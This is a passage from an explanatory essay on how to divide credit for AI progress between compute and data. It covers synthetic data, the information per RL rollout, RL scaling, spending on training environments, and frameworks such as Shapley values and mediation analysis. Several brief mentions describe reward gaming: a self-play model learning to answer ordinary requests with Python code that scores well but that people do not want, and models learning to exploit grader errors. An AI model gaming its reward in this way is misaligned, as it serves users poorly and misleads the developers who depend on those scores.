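| Hiding random tokens, in addition to strong weight decay | About 1.3 times |
| Rewrites by an outside model | 1.48 times |
| Rewrites of each page joined into one long document | 1.64 times |
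| Generated reasoning inserted into each page | 1.80 times |

The last three rows come from the 2026 study of rewriting by Kim and colleagues, which used an outside model trained on far more than 200 million tokens. They report that rewriting and ensembling work together, but the rows use different baselines, so multiplying the figures would overstate the total.

The largest saving comes from an experiment in continued pretraining, also in Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies averaged 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens, which they call a 17.5-fold saving. But the copy trained on the full collection used an earlier team's settings, and smaller training batches alone had raised the score from training on 4 billion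 tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Some of the saving therefore probably comes from better tuning.

### When repeats and rewrites stop helping

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, put repetition and paraphrasing on one scale by counting each extra token as a fraction η of a fresh one:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens. In the fit, adding r copies of the original text helps as much as adding fresh text R × (1 − e^(−r/R)) times as long as the original, so the added copies can never be worth more than R times the original's length in fresh text.

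With their constants, R is about 4 for plain repetition in a network with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter. The first repeat is worth 0.88 of a fresh copy. Ten repeats are worth about 3.7 fresh copies in total, and a million are worth about 4. R falls as networks grow, and faster for paraphrases than for repeats. Qin and colleagues project that paraphrasing becomes ineffective from about 7 billion parameters, although the largest network they trained had 600 million.

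Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, dispute that projection. They also count the compute used for rewriting, which Qin and colleagues leave out. Rewriting a token takes about 4 operations per parameter of the rewriter, half for reading the original and half for writing the new version. Training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter of the new model.

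When human text was plentiful and a ready-made model of 1.7 billion parameters did the rewriting, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% in a small run to 32% in a run of 10²² operations. The large run trained a model of 22 billion parameters, so rewriting took less than 2% of the compute. That model reached a loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained on human text alone with the same compute.

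That is a clear gain at three times the size where Qin and colleagues expected paraphrasing to fail, but their projection concerns a limited supply of text, and the 22-billion-parameter model had as much fresh text as it needed. About a third of the average gain came from one of the 16 test sources, a collection of programming code. The rewriter had trained on a lot of code, so the new model probably gained knowledge from the rewriter as well as making better use of the web pages. The rewrites made almost no difference on one ordinary collection of web text.

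In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues largely removed that outside help. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text, used 1,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to rewrite, and had it rewrite the same 5 billion tokens to train a new model of the same size. A mixture of rewrites and originals beat the best run on the originals alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% to 71% as the compute budget grew from 3 to 24 passes over the text. On question answering, the originals alone were better up to a budget of 6 passes.

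The rewriter contained little information that wasn't in the 5 billion tokens, so most of the gain must have come from making their contents easier to learn. This is good evidence that compute can replace some human text without a stronger teacher. The models were small, though, and rewriting helped less with text from a different web collection.

### At most one bit per rollout

A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information on average by the formula given earlier, and 0.81 bits if the model succeeds 25% of the time. This amount doesn't depend on the length of the rollout, because the model writes the tokens itself and only the score comes from outside. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, 0.81 bits is about 0.00008 bits per token. A tool that returned web pages or measurements during the rollout could bring in more information.

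In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this makes RL very inefficient. In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token. Ord estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later, when the model can already guess much of what comes next. A rollout on a hard maths problem can exceed 10,000 tokens, and one on a long software task might reach a million. Ord concludes that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same compute.

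Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. A reward that gives partial credit can also provide more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. It nearly always helps to know whether a solution worked, but it rarely helps to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

An experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, suggests that a small amount of information can be enough to improve a model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts for each, and it became better at maths. The pass-or-fail results of all the rollouts, about 1.6 million, would fit in a 205-kilobyte file.

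The researchers then had a language model sort the solutions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic reduction. On average, the original model used 3.24 strategies per question and the trained model used 2.66. Only 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Picking one of four familiar strategies takes 2 bits of information. If pretraining has supplied the strategies, RL may make a large difference with little information.

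### How RL gains grow with compute

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated the returns to RL compute and to longer reasoning from charts that OpenAI had published for its o1 model. On the AIME maths competition, 100 times as much RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning.

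Ord then estimated how much RL it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which had usually involved 100 times as much pretraining compute. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, Ord equated that jump with 1,000 times as much compute when the model is used, and so with a million times as much RL. But Jones's rate, 15 times as much compute in use for every 10 times in training, implies a factor of about 225 instead of 1,000, which would lower the RL figure to around 50,000. Jones's rate comes from the game Hex, which may be a poor guide to language models, so either number is a guess.

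The one-bit limit can't explain this slow growth by itself. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute per bit, it would start further behind, but its score would rise just as much with every tenfold increase in compute. Growth would be slower only if the information per operation kept falling during training, which longer rollouts could cause.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord's estimates but doesn't address the one-bit argument. It agrees that much of the benefit of RL comes from longer reasoning, but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts contain few points. Better algorithms can also change the gain from added compute. In one comparison at much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute.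 Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

Newer studies haven't established a single rate at which performance improves with compute. Cheng and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve to their training runs, one that rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute and one that levels off. How well the curves predicted later performance depended on the training problems and the subject of the test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which looks at RL outside language modelling, finds that the best model size and settings follow power laws in compute. That helps a developer plan a run, but it doesn't show how much compute better reasoning requires.

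### Where the money goes

Public accounts show only part of what developers spend on making data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of training released models with each company's total research spending on compute:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
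| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder covers experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of it went to generating data. The final runs also generate some data, because they include RL, so comparing them with the remainder doesn't show how compute is divided between learning and generating data.

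A company can also get data from a competitor's compute. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train on. As with the second laboratory in the earlier example, the computation that produced those answers doesn't count towards MiniMax's training compute, although MiniMax may have paid for access.

RL takes a growing share of the compute in the final training run. Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about 5.3 million rollouts. Even if they averaged 10,000 tokens, generating and learning from them would have taken only about 0.5% as much compute as pretraining the base model. By July 2025, according to Ord, a chart from xAI suggested Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to the same point. Once the two are equal, using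 ten times as much RL multiplies the compute for the whole run by 5.5, so developers can no longer scale up RL while barely increasing the total.

### Paying people for tasks and environments

More RL compute is of little use without suitable tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build RL environments, apparently around the start of 2026. Most task prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases a complex software task could cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website for a model to practise on cost about $20,000, and a good copy of a product such as Slack cost about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones.

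They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company in this market, that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during RL. At the usual prices, a task therefore costs 8% to 83% as much as the compute used to train on it. A laboratory that buys cheap, badly made tasks may waste more money on compute than it saves on the tasks.

The suppliers of environments include specialised startups and companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Laboratories have also been building more environments themselves, to avoid suppliers' margins and keep their plans secret. Software companies sometimes help, since they know their own products best. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. That is much less than OpenAI's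 projected research spending on compute for 2026, which was about $19 billion.

Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. At 2%, a score provides only 0.14 bits of information on average, compared with 0.88 at 70%, so buyers clearly consider more than the number of bits when they choose tasks. A rare success on a hard task can provide an example of something the model seldom does, which another success on an easy task usually wouldn't.

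The hardest part of making training tasks is increasing their number without lowering their quality. One founder said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried about contractors who let a language model write the tasks for them. Compute can also produce tasks cheaply this way, but someone then has to check which ones are good.

### What more chips don't supply

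Compute can't replace the information that physical experiments provide about how the world happens to be, but it can reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one in 1,000 recipes for a battery material works, and 90% of the good recipes and 1% of the bad ones pass a simulated test. Out of 10,000 recipes, 9 of the 10 good ones and about 100 bad ones would pass. A laboratory could find those nine good recipes with about 109 tests, whereas finding nine by testing at random would usually take over 8,000.

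The laboratory would still need earlier experiments to know how often the simulation was wrong. Using RL to find recipes that score well in the simulation would make the problem worse, because it would favour recipes whose simulated scores are too high. Software should be easier to simulate because its behaviour is all in the code, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies were too buggy to be useful.

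Slow outcomes are a problem even when they are easy to measure. A model that manages a month-long project might get one pass-or-fail result at the end. Ord quotes the software developer Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." More chips can run many projects at once, but if the result depends on how customers or patients respond, the first one still takes a month. Developers can reward intermediate steps or have a model predict the outcome, but the predictions are only as good as the record of past projects and are weakest for strategies nobody has tried.

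Human preferences are easier to imitate. A reward model trained on people's past choices can score millions of answers without new human ratings. But as the Language Self-Play experiment showed, a model can learn to give answers that score well but that people wouldn't want, such as Python code in reply to ordinary requests. Finding out what people want from a new kind of product requires people who use it. Companies with many users therefore have an advantage. Barber and Denain cite the coding company Cursor, which can build training tasks from its user data.

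Open-ended work also lacks a complete verifier. A test suite can show that a program runs correctly, but programs that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how easy they are to maintain. Grading models can judge such differences at low cost, and training still works when their marks contain a fair amount of random error. Errors that the model can learn to cause are much more harmful. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named this as their main concern about quality, and one founder said that making a grader robust takes "many many iterations". Compute can help by producing thousands of high-scoring answers for inspection, but someone with good judgement still has to notice which ones don't deserve their score.

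## Does buying data with compute make the credit question ill-posed?

A question is ill-posed if it has no single answer until someone specifies something it leaves out. "How far is Leeds?" is ill-posed because the answer depends on where you start. The question of how much of AI's progress came from compute and how much from data can be ill-posed for two separate reasons. First, compute and data may each achieve little without the other, which can be true even if people collected all the data. Second, compute may have produced the data, which happens only with self-play and synthetic data.

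### Compute, data or verifiers?

In the best-known case for compute, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the RL researcher Rich Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods built around human knowledge, because computation kept getting cheaper. In chess, massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who wanted programs that understood the game. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton writes that building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off. He counts self-play as a way to bring "massive computation" to bear. Cowsik and colleagues say that a model that generates its own pretraining data extends this lesson to the data itself.

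Ten years earlier, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), had made the best-known case for data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They asked why computers had done better at translation and speech recognition than at tasks that look easier, such as sorting documents by topic. They answered that people translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons, so huge numbers of examples already existed. Few people routinely sort documents by topic, so researchers had to pay for the labels. They also described a program that fills a gap in a photograph with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions.

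The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Halevy and colleagues argued against elaborate hand-written theories of language, and Sutton argued against hand-written knowledge in general. Sutton even mentions "huge training sets" alongside computation when explaining the progress in speech recognition. Neither essay compares more compute with more data, so they offer little help in dividing the credit between compute and data.

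Some later writers rank data above compute. After a year of training models at OpenAI, jbetker (2023) reports in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that models trained on the same dataset for long enough behaved almost identically, whatever their architecture. On this view, the dataset determines what a model does, and compute is a means of approximating the dataset.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a related argument about forecasting, where progress is often divided into compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning everything else. The essay argues that much of this remainder is better data. For example, it says that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, mostly because of its training data. By its own account, the essay offers little detailed evidence. It proposes testing the claim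 by training old and new model designs on old and new data with equal compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment of this kind, using model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was worth as much as 12.0 times the compute, while switching recipes was worth 3.7 times. This is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small models on ten fairly easy tests. But the experiment compared data with recipes, not with compute, and didn't examine synthetic data.

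Others think that the scarce input is now the verifier. According to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, how easily developers can train AI on a task depends on how easily they can check it. The essay lists five conditions:

- people agree on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the score closely tracks quality
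- the score ranks solutions instead of just passing or failing them

The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones meets all five conditions. A new diet is easy to propose, but testing whether it helps people takes years. Barber and Denain likewise call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck.

A post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly dismisses the idea that better environments will push progress above its existing trend. That could be true even if better environments contribute to progress, because developers may already need steadily better ones just to stay on the trend.

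*The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) combines all three positions. Patel attributes AI's improvement mainly to more and better data and to the compute used to develop that data, and describes RL as a kind of synthetic data generation that uses compute and a verifier. If this description is right, the three camps are each describing a different part of one process, at least for RL.

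### Two inputs that need each other

Suppose a developer measures the performance of four models, with these invented results:

| | Little data | Much data |
|---|---|---|
| Little compute | 10 | 20 |
| Much compute | 20 | 60 |

Going from little compute and data to a lot of both raises performance by 50 points. If the developer adds the compute first, performance rises from 10 to 20, and then to 60 with the data, so compute seems to account for 10 points and data for 40. If the developer adds the data first, the final model is the same, but data seems to account for 10 points and compute for 40.

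More compute alone adds 10 points, more data alone adds 10, and the other 30 appear only when the developer has both. This interaction doesn't depend on where the data came from. Water and fertiliser can interact in the same way to increase a crop's yield.

One way to get a single number is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. It averages what an input adds over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here compute and data each get (10 + 40) ÷ 2 = 25 points. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used Shapley values to divide credit for progress in image classification, and found that better algorithms had been roughly as important as more compute.

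The Shapley value is attractive because the credits always add up to the whole gain, and an input that never adds anything gets no credit. But the 25 points it gives to compute are an average of the 10 points the developer would gain from compute alone and the 40 points the final model would lose without the extra compute. That average depends on the decision to give both orders equal weight.

The split of credit also depends on how we list the inputs. Suppose a self-play project gains 60 points if it has generation compute, learning compute and the rules of the game, and nothing if any of them is missing. If we treat compute as a single input, compute and the rules get 30 points each. If we list the two kinds of compute separately, each of the three inputs gets 20, so compute as a whole gets 40, even though the project is the same.

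*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) encounters this problem in markets where sellers derive some datasets from others. It concludes that anyone dividing the credit has to state which contributions to value separately and which ones depend on which. One natural rule considers only orders in which an input comes before anything made from it. If compute made the data in the table above, only the compute-first order remains, so compute gets 10 points and data gets 40, and compute gets no credit for making the data.

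Interactions between compute and algorithms can be large in practice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. At 2017 compute levels, the paper estimates the gap at about 77 times. The transformer's advantage therefore depended on how much compute a developer had.

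Inputs can also overlap instead of reinforcing one another. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from a set of improvements and got a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in compute. The actual reduction from using the improvements together was 7.9-fold.

### When causes can be apportioned

Geneticists argued about how to divide credit between interacting causes long before AI researchers did. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974, reprinted 2006) imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick makes no sense as a way to divide the credit. Lewontin argued that, for the same reason, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his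 genes and how many from his environment.

The usual workaround was to ask about differences between people instead. Analysis of variance divides the variation in height across a population into a part associated with genes and a part associated with environment. Lewontin replied that this answers a different question, and that the answer holds only for the population studied. In a field where every plant has the same soil and water, nearly all the variation in height will come from genes, even though both soil and water affect how tall plants grow.

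The same objection applies to jbetker's models. They converged on their datasets when they had "enough weights and training time", so compute wasn't limiting any of them. Differences among such models must come from something else, such as the data. A researcher who trained a hundred models on one dataset, with very different amounts of compute, would find that compute explained nearly all the differences between them. Both observations can be accurate, and neither shows that data or compute deserves a fixed share of the credit.

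Lewontin allowed an exception for effects that simply add. If extra data is worth the same number of points however much compute the developer has, the order doesn't matter and everyone gets the same split. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober also made the possibility of dividing credit depend on how the causes combine. If one person pushes a cart with a force of 30 newtons and another pushes it the same way with 20, we can say exactly what each contributed to the total. But a field's area is its length multiplied by its width, so we can't say how much of the area comes from each.

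Language models offer an odd mixture of the two. The formula for a model's loss given earlier,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

has separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the amount of data, D. Suppose a larger network cuts its term from 0.4 to 0.2 and more data cuts the other from 0.6 to 0.3. The loss falls by 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from the network and 0.3 from the data, in whichever order the developer makes the changes.

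The formula separates the effects of parameters (N) and data (D), but compute is roughly proportional to N times D. For a fixed amount of compute, more data therefore means a smaller network. If we rewrite the formula in terms of compute and data, the effect of each depends on the other.

Whether model and data effects seem independent also depends on how we measure performance. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that simply adding a model effect to a data effect accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores, so the two seem nearly independent. They look much less independent when measured as savings in compute. If they were independent, the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44, but the joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The scores and the savings come from different compute budgets, and the tests are noisy, but a gap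 that large is hard to explain by noise alone.

### When compute makes the data

Statisticians use mediation analysis when one cause works partly through another. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, and lower blood pressure prevents strokes. The drug's total effect is the change in strokes when patients take it. Its direct effect is the change that would remain if their blood pressure stayed the same. If the drug works only by lowering blood pressure, it can have a large total effect but no direct effect.

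Generation compute is like that drug. The second laboratory in the earlier example got the same model without it, so generation compute has no effect when the games are held fixed. But without it there would have been no games, so its total effect was the whole improvement. In AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, nearly all the compute went to generating games.

Mediation analysis doesn't remove the interaction between data and learning compute. If the extra compute in the table both produces the extra data and allows more learning, the total effect of compute is 50 points, from 10 to 60. The direct effect, with the amount of data held at its old level, is 10 points. The effect through data, with learning compute held at its old level, is also 10 points. The remaining 30 points require both the extra data and the extra learning compute.

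Barber and Denain report that laboratories reuse successful RL rollouts as examples in supervised training, so the same rollouts can count first as compute and later as data within a single company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as three drivers of progress and counts synthetic data as data, whereas the EU's guidelines count the calculation behind it as training compute. Either choice is reasonable, but adding the EU's measure of compute to the report's measure of data would count synthetic data twice.

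Economists avoid the same mistake with intermediate goods, which firms use up in making other goods. Suppose a farmer sells wheat for £1, a miller turns it into flour and sells that for £2, and a baker sells the bread for £4. The sales add up to £7, but the economy has produced only £4 worth of bread. So economists credit each business with the value it added: £1 for the farmer, £1 for the miller and £2 for the baker. Synthetic data is like the flour. We can credit the flour, or credit the farmer and miller who produced it, but we shouldn't count the flour and the wheat as two separate contributions.

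Growth accounting estimates how much of an increase in economic output comes from increases in each input. Economists call the remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies this method to the time people save when they use language models for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It attributes 56% of the saving to more training compute and the other 44% to a residual that it calls algorithmic progress.

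Synthetic data makes such a residual hard to interpret. If a developer reports only the compute used to train the final model, any improvement from the compute that generated its data falls into the residual and looks like better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because the term also covers better data.

### A worked example

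Suppose that a model's output, by some measure of how useful it is, depends on compute C and data D:

output = C^0.3 × D^0.4

Suppose also that the developer makes data from compute and from outside inputs H, such as human text, rules, verifiers and measurements:

D = C^0.5 × H^0.5

The numbers are invented. Putting the second equation into the first gives

output = C^0.3 × (C^0.5 × H^0.5)^0.4 = C^0.5 × H^0.2

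Compute's exponent has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, because it now includes the 0.2 that works through data. Outside inputs keep the other 0.2. The table shows what ten times as much of each input does to output:

| Ten times as much | Held fixed | Output is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Data | 2.0 |
| Data | Compute | 2.5 |
| Compute | Outside inputs | 3.2 |
| Outside inputs | Compute | 1.6 |

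If compute and outside inputs both grow tenfold, data also grows tenfold and output grows about fivefold. Treating compute and data as the inputs divides this growth in the ratio 0.3 to 0.4, with 43% credited to compute and 57% to data. Treating data as an intermediate good divides it in the ratio 0.5 to 0.2, with 71% credited to compute and 29% to outside inputs. The largest share therefore moves from data to compute, even though both calculations use the same model.

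The credit reversed only because the data was reclassified, not because compute and data interact. The inputs multiply, so ten times the compute doubles output whether the developer adds it before or after the data. The order would matter again if gains were measured in points instead of multiples.

Reclassifying the data can only move credit towards compute. It widens any lead compute already has when data counts as a separate input, and it can overturn a lead for data. In this example, outside inputs would still lead only if compute's exponent in making data were below 0.125 instead of 0.5, with outside inputs making up the rest. If people collected all the data, that exponent would be zero and the two accounts would give the same result.

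Suppose instead that compute grows a hundredfold while outside inputs stay the same. Output grows tenfold, and compute gets all the credit for the growth, even though output would be zero without outside inputs. Growth accounting credits only inputs that changed. The rules of Go were the same in 2017 as in 1997, so they get no credit for the progress of computer Go, yet AlphaGo Zero couldn't have trained without them.

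Real exponents aren't constant either, so a share that someone calculates for one method and one budget may be wrong for the next.

### Ill-posed, or only underspecified?

The best reply to this argument is that it shows only that people have left the credit question incomplete. "How far is Leeds?" is incomplete in the same way without a starting point, but distance is still meaningful. The answer to the credit question is 2.0 or 3.2, depending on whether generation compute counts as compute, what is held fixed and what the comparison is.

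The reply succeeds for data that compute produced. Every number in the worked example follows from the same two equations, and each is the answer to a reasonable question. If two people knew exactly how AlphaGo Zero learned and agreed on whether to hold the games fixed, they would have nothing left to dispute about its generation compute.

It handles interaction less well. In the table with 10, 20, 20 and 60, we can fix the starting point, the end point and the meaning of every word. We then know that performance would have been 20 without the extra compute and also 20 with only the extra compute. We still don't know what share of the 50-point gain belongs to compute, because the inputs produced most of it jointly. A Shapley split assigns compute a share by adding a rule about fairness, and a different rule would give a different share.

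A defender can answer, fairly up to a point, that choosing a rule for dividing credit is just another way to make the question specific. The philosopher Northcott agrees with Lewontin that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength, but argues that a better measure exists. Still, someone who asks how far away Leeds is has a starting point in mind, even if they forgot to mention it, while someone who asks how much of AI's progress came from compute has probably never thought about how to divide a joint effect. There may be no intended meaning to recover in the second case.

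The credit question is ill-posed, but we can fix most forms of it by saying what we mean. Self-play has not made it meaningless to compare compute with data. No single percentage can divide the credit between them for every purpose, but this was already true when people collected all the data.

Leaving the question vague does some harm because each side can pick the version that suits it. Someone who favours compute can use it to generate data and report the total effect, while someone who favours data can hold compute fixed and switch datasets. Both will find good evidence, but it won't address the other's claim.

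It is also unclear how far back to trace credit. If we trace synthetic text back to the compute that generated it, we should also trace it to the human text that trained the generator. We could go further, since companies buy chips partly with money they earned from models trained on human text. To define a total effect, we need to state a starting point. For a developer, a sensible one is the set of inputs whose amounts it must choose, such as C and H in the example.

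### Four versions of the question

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the questions people ultimately care about, which concern the future, from the more concrete ones that existing data can help answer. The credit question also mixes past and future. It has at least four versions, and each one needs different things fixed before it has an answer:

| Version | What someone has to fix |
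|---|---|
| What caused a past advance? | The advance, the alternative to compare it with, and whether generated data counts separately |
| What would one more unit of each input add now? | The units, the current amounts, and what stays the same |
| What limits future progress? | The goal, the period, and how fast each input can grow |
| What should a developer buy? | The goal, the budget, the prices, and what the developer already has |

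To say what caused a past advance, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Without compute for self-play, TD-Gammon would have had no games to learn from and would have kept playing at random. The version that saw only the raw board ended up about as strong as Neurogammon, which learned from expert games. So self-play was essential to TD-Gammon, but a program about as strong as its raw-board version already existed without self-play.

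Sometimes credit is hard to assign only because we lack evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that better algorithms and more compute tended to arrive together, so it is hard to tell from past models which contributed more. An experiment that varies only one of them can supply the missing evidence. More evidence can't settle how to divide credit for the 30 points that need both inputs, because we already know everything about those points.

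Being able to turn compute into data now doesn't change how credit should be divided for earlier advances built on collected human data. Halevy and colleagues attributed the success of machine translation to the huge stock of translations that bodies such as the European Union had produced for their own use. Extra chips in 2009 wouldn't have produced those translations, because no program then could write good ones. If a model can write them now, that affects what a developer should do next, but not what the earlier systems learned from. In terms of the worked example, compute's exponent in making the data was zero at the time, so compute's total effect equaled its direct effect.

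Compute and data still interact in those older systems, which needed computers as well as translations. Some advances also combine collected and generated data. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played itself, so we would have to assign credit separately for each stage. With recent language models, it can be hard even to tell collected data from generated data, since DeepSeek found text by OpenAI's models among the web pages it had gathered.

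The gain from one more unit of compute or data depends on how much of each a developer already has, so two laboratories could correctly give opposite answers about which would add more. In the first table, a developer with little of both gains 10 points from either input. One who already has a lot of data gains 40 points from compute, and one who already has a lot of compute gains 40 from data.

The answer also depends on the units, because an extra arithmetic operation and an extra web page can't be compared directly. We might compare a 10% increase in each, or what each adds per dollar. In the worked example, 10% more compute raises output by 4.9% if some of it goes into making data, and by 2.9% if the data stays fixed. A 10% increase in outside inputs raises output by 1.9%.

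The input that contributed most to past progress may not be the one that limits future progress. An input that was always plentiful may get little credit for past growth and still become the limit when it runs out. In the worked example, if compute and outside inputs grow together, doubling output takes about 2.7 times as much of each. If outside inputs stop growing, it takes 4 times as much compute. Using these exponents also assumes, generously, that enough extra compute can make up for any shortage of outside inputs. If a model can learn only so much from each task and nobody writes new tasks, no amount of compute will make up for the shortage.

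Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* considers several kinds of data shortage that might slow a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI. One is a lack of coverage, where existing data doesn't show some skill at all. The paper's examples are operating factory machines, and the steps of building a financial model in Excel when a company's data contains only finished models.

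Compute could help much more with financial modelling than with operating a factory machine. A spreadsheet program runs on a chip, so an AI model could practise building financial models if someone supplied a good way to check them. Practising on a factory machine requires either the machine or an accurate simulation of it.

A shortage of verifiers may not be permanent either. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that preparation can make a task easier to check, for example by writing an answer key for a maths competition or thorough tests for a program. Whether verifiers limit progress over five years therefore depends on how fast people and models can build them, as well as on how many exist today.

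A developer deciding what to buy can ignore credit. The worked example can be redone with separate exponents for learning compute (0.3), generation compute (0.2) and outside inputs (0.2). If prices are constant, the developer gets the most output by spending in proportion to the exponents, which means 43% on learning compute, 29% on generation compute and 29% on outside inputs. These shares are the same whether generation compute is classed as compute or as data.

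*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* gives advice of this sort. It cites a project that trained models 7.7 times as fast by rephrasing web documents, and argues that data keeps its value longer than a model does, since a dataset built in 2024 can still train models in 2026. Those are good reasons to devote more compute to data than developers once did, but they don't show that the share should be 80%. The right share depends on how much another chip-hour would add in each use, which varies widely. By the earlier estimates, generation took 67% to 80% of the compute when Maini and colleagues rewrote web pages, and well over 99% for AlphaGo Zero.

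Similar caution applies to buying tasks for RL. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a developer spends $2,400 of compute on each task, but Mechanize sells tasks and so has an interest in a high figure. The estimate assumes that the developer uses each task five times, with 64 attempts each time, and that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. The figure of 64 comes from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. With 16 attempts, the total falls to $600, and a badly made task wastes a quarter as much compute.
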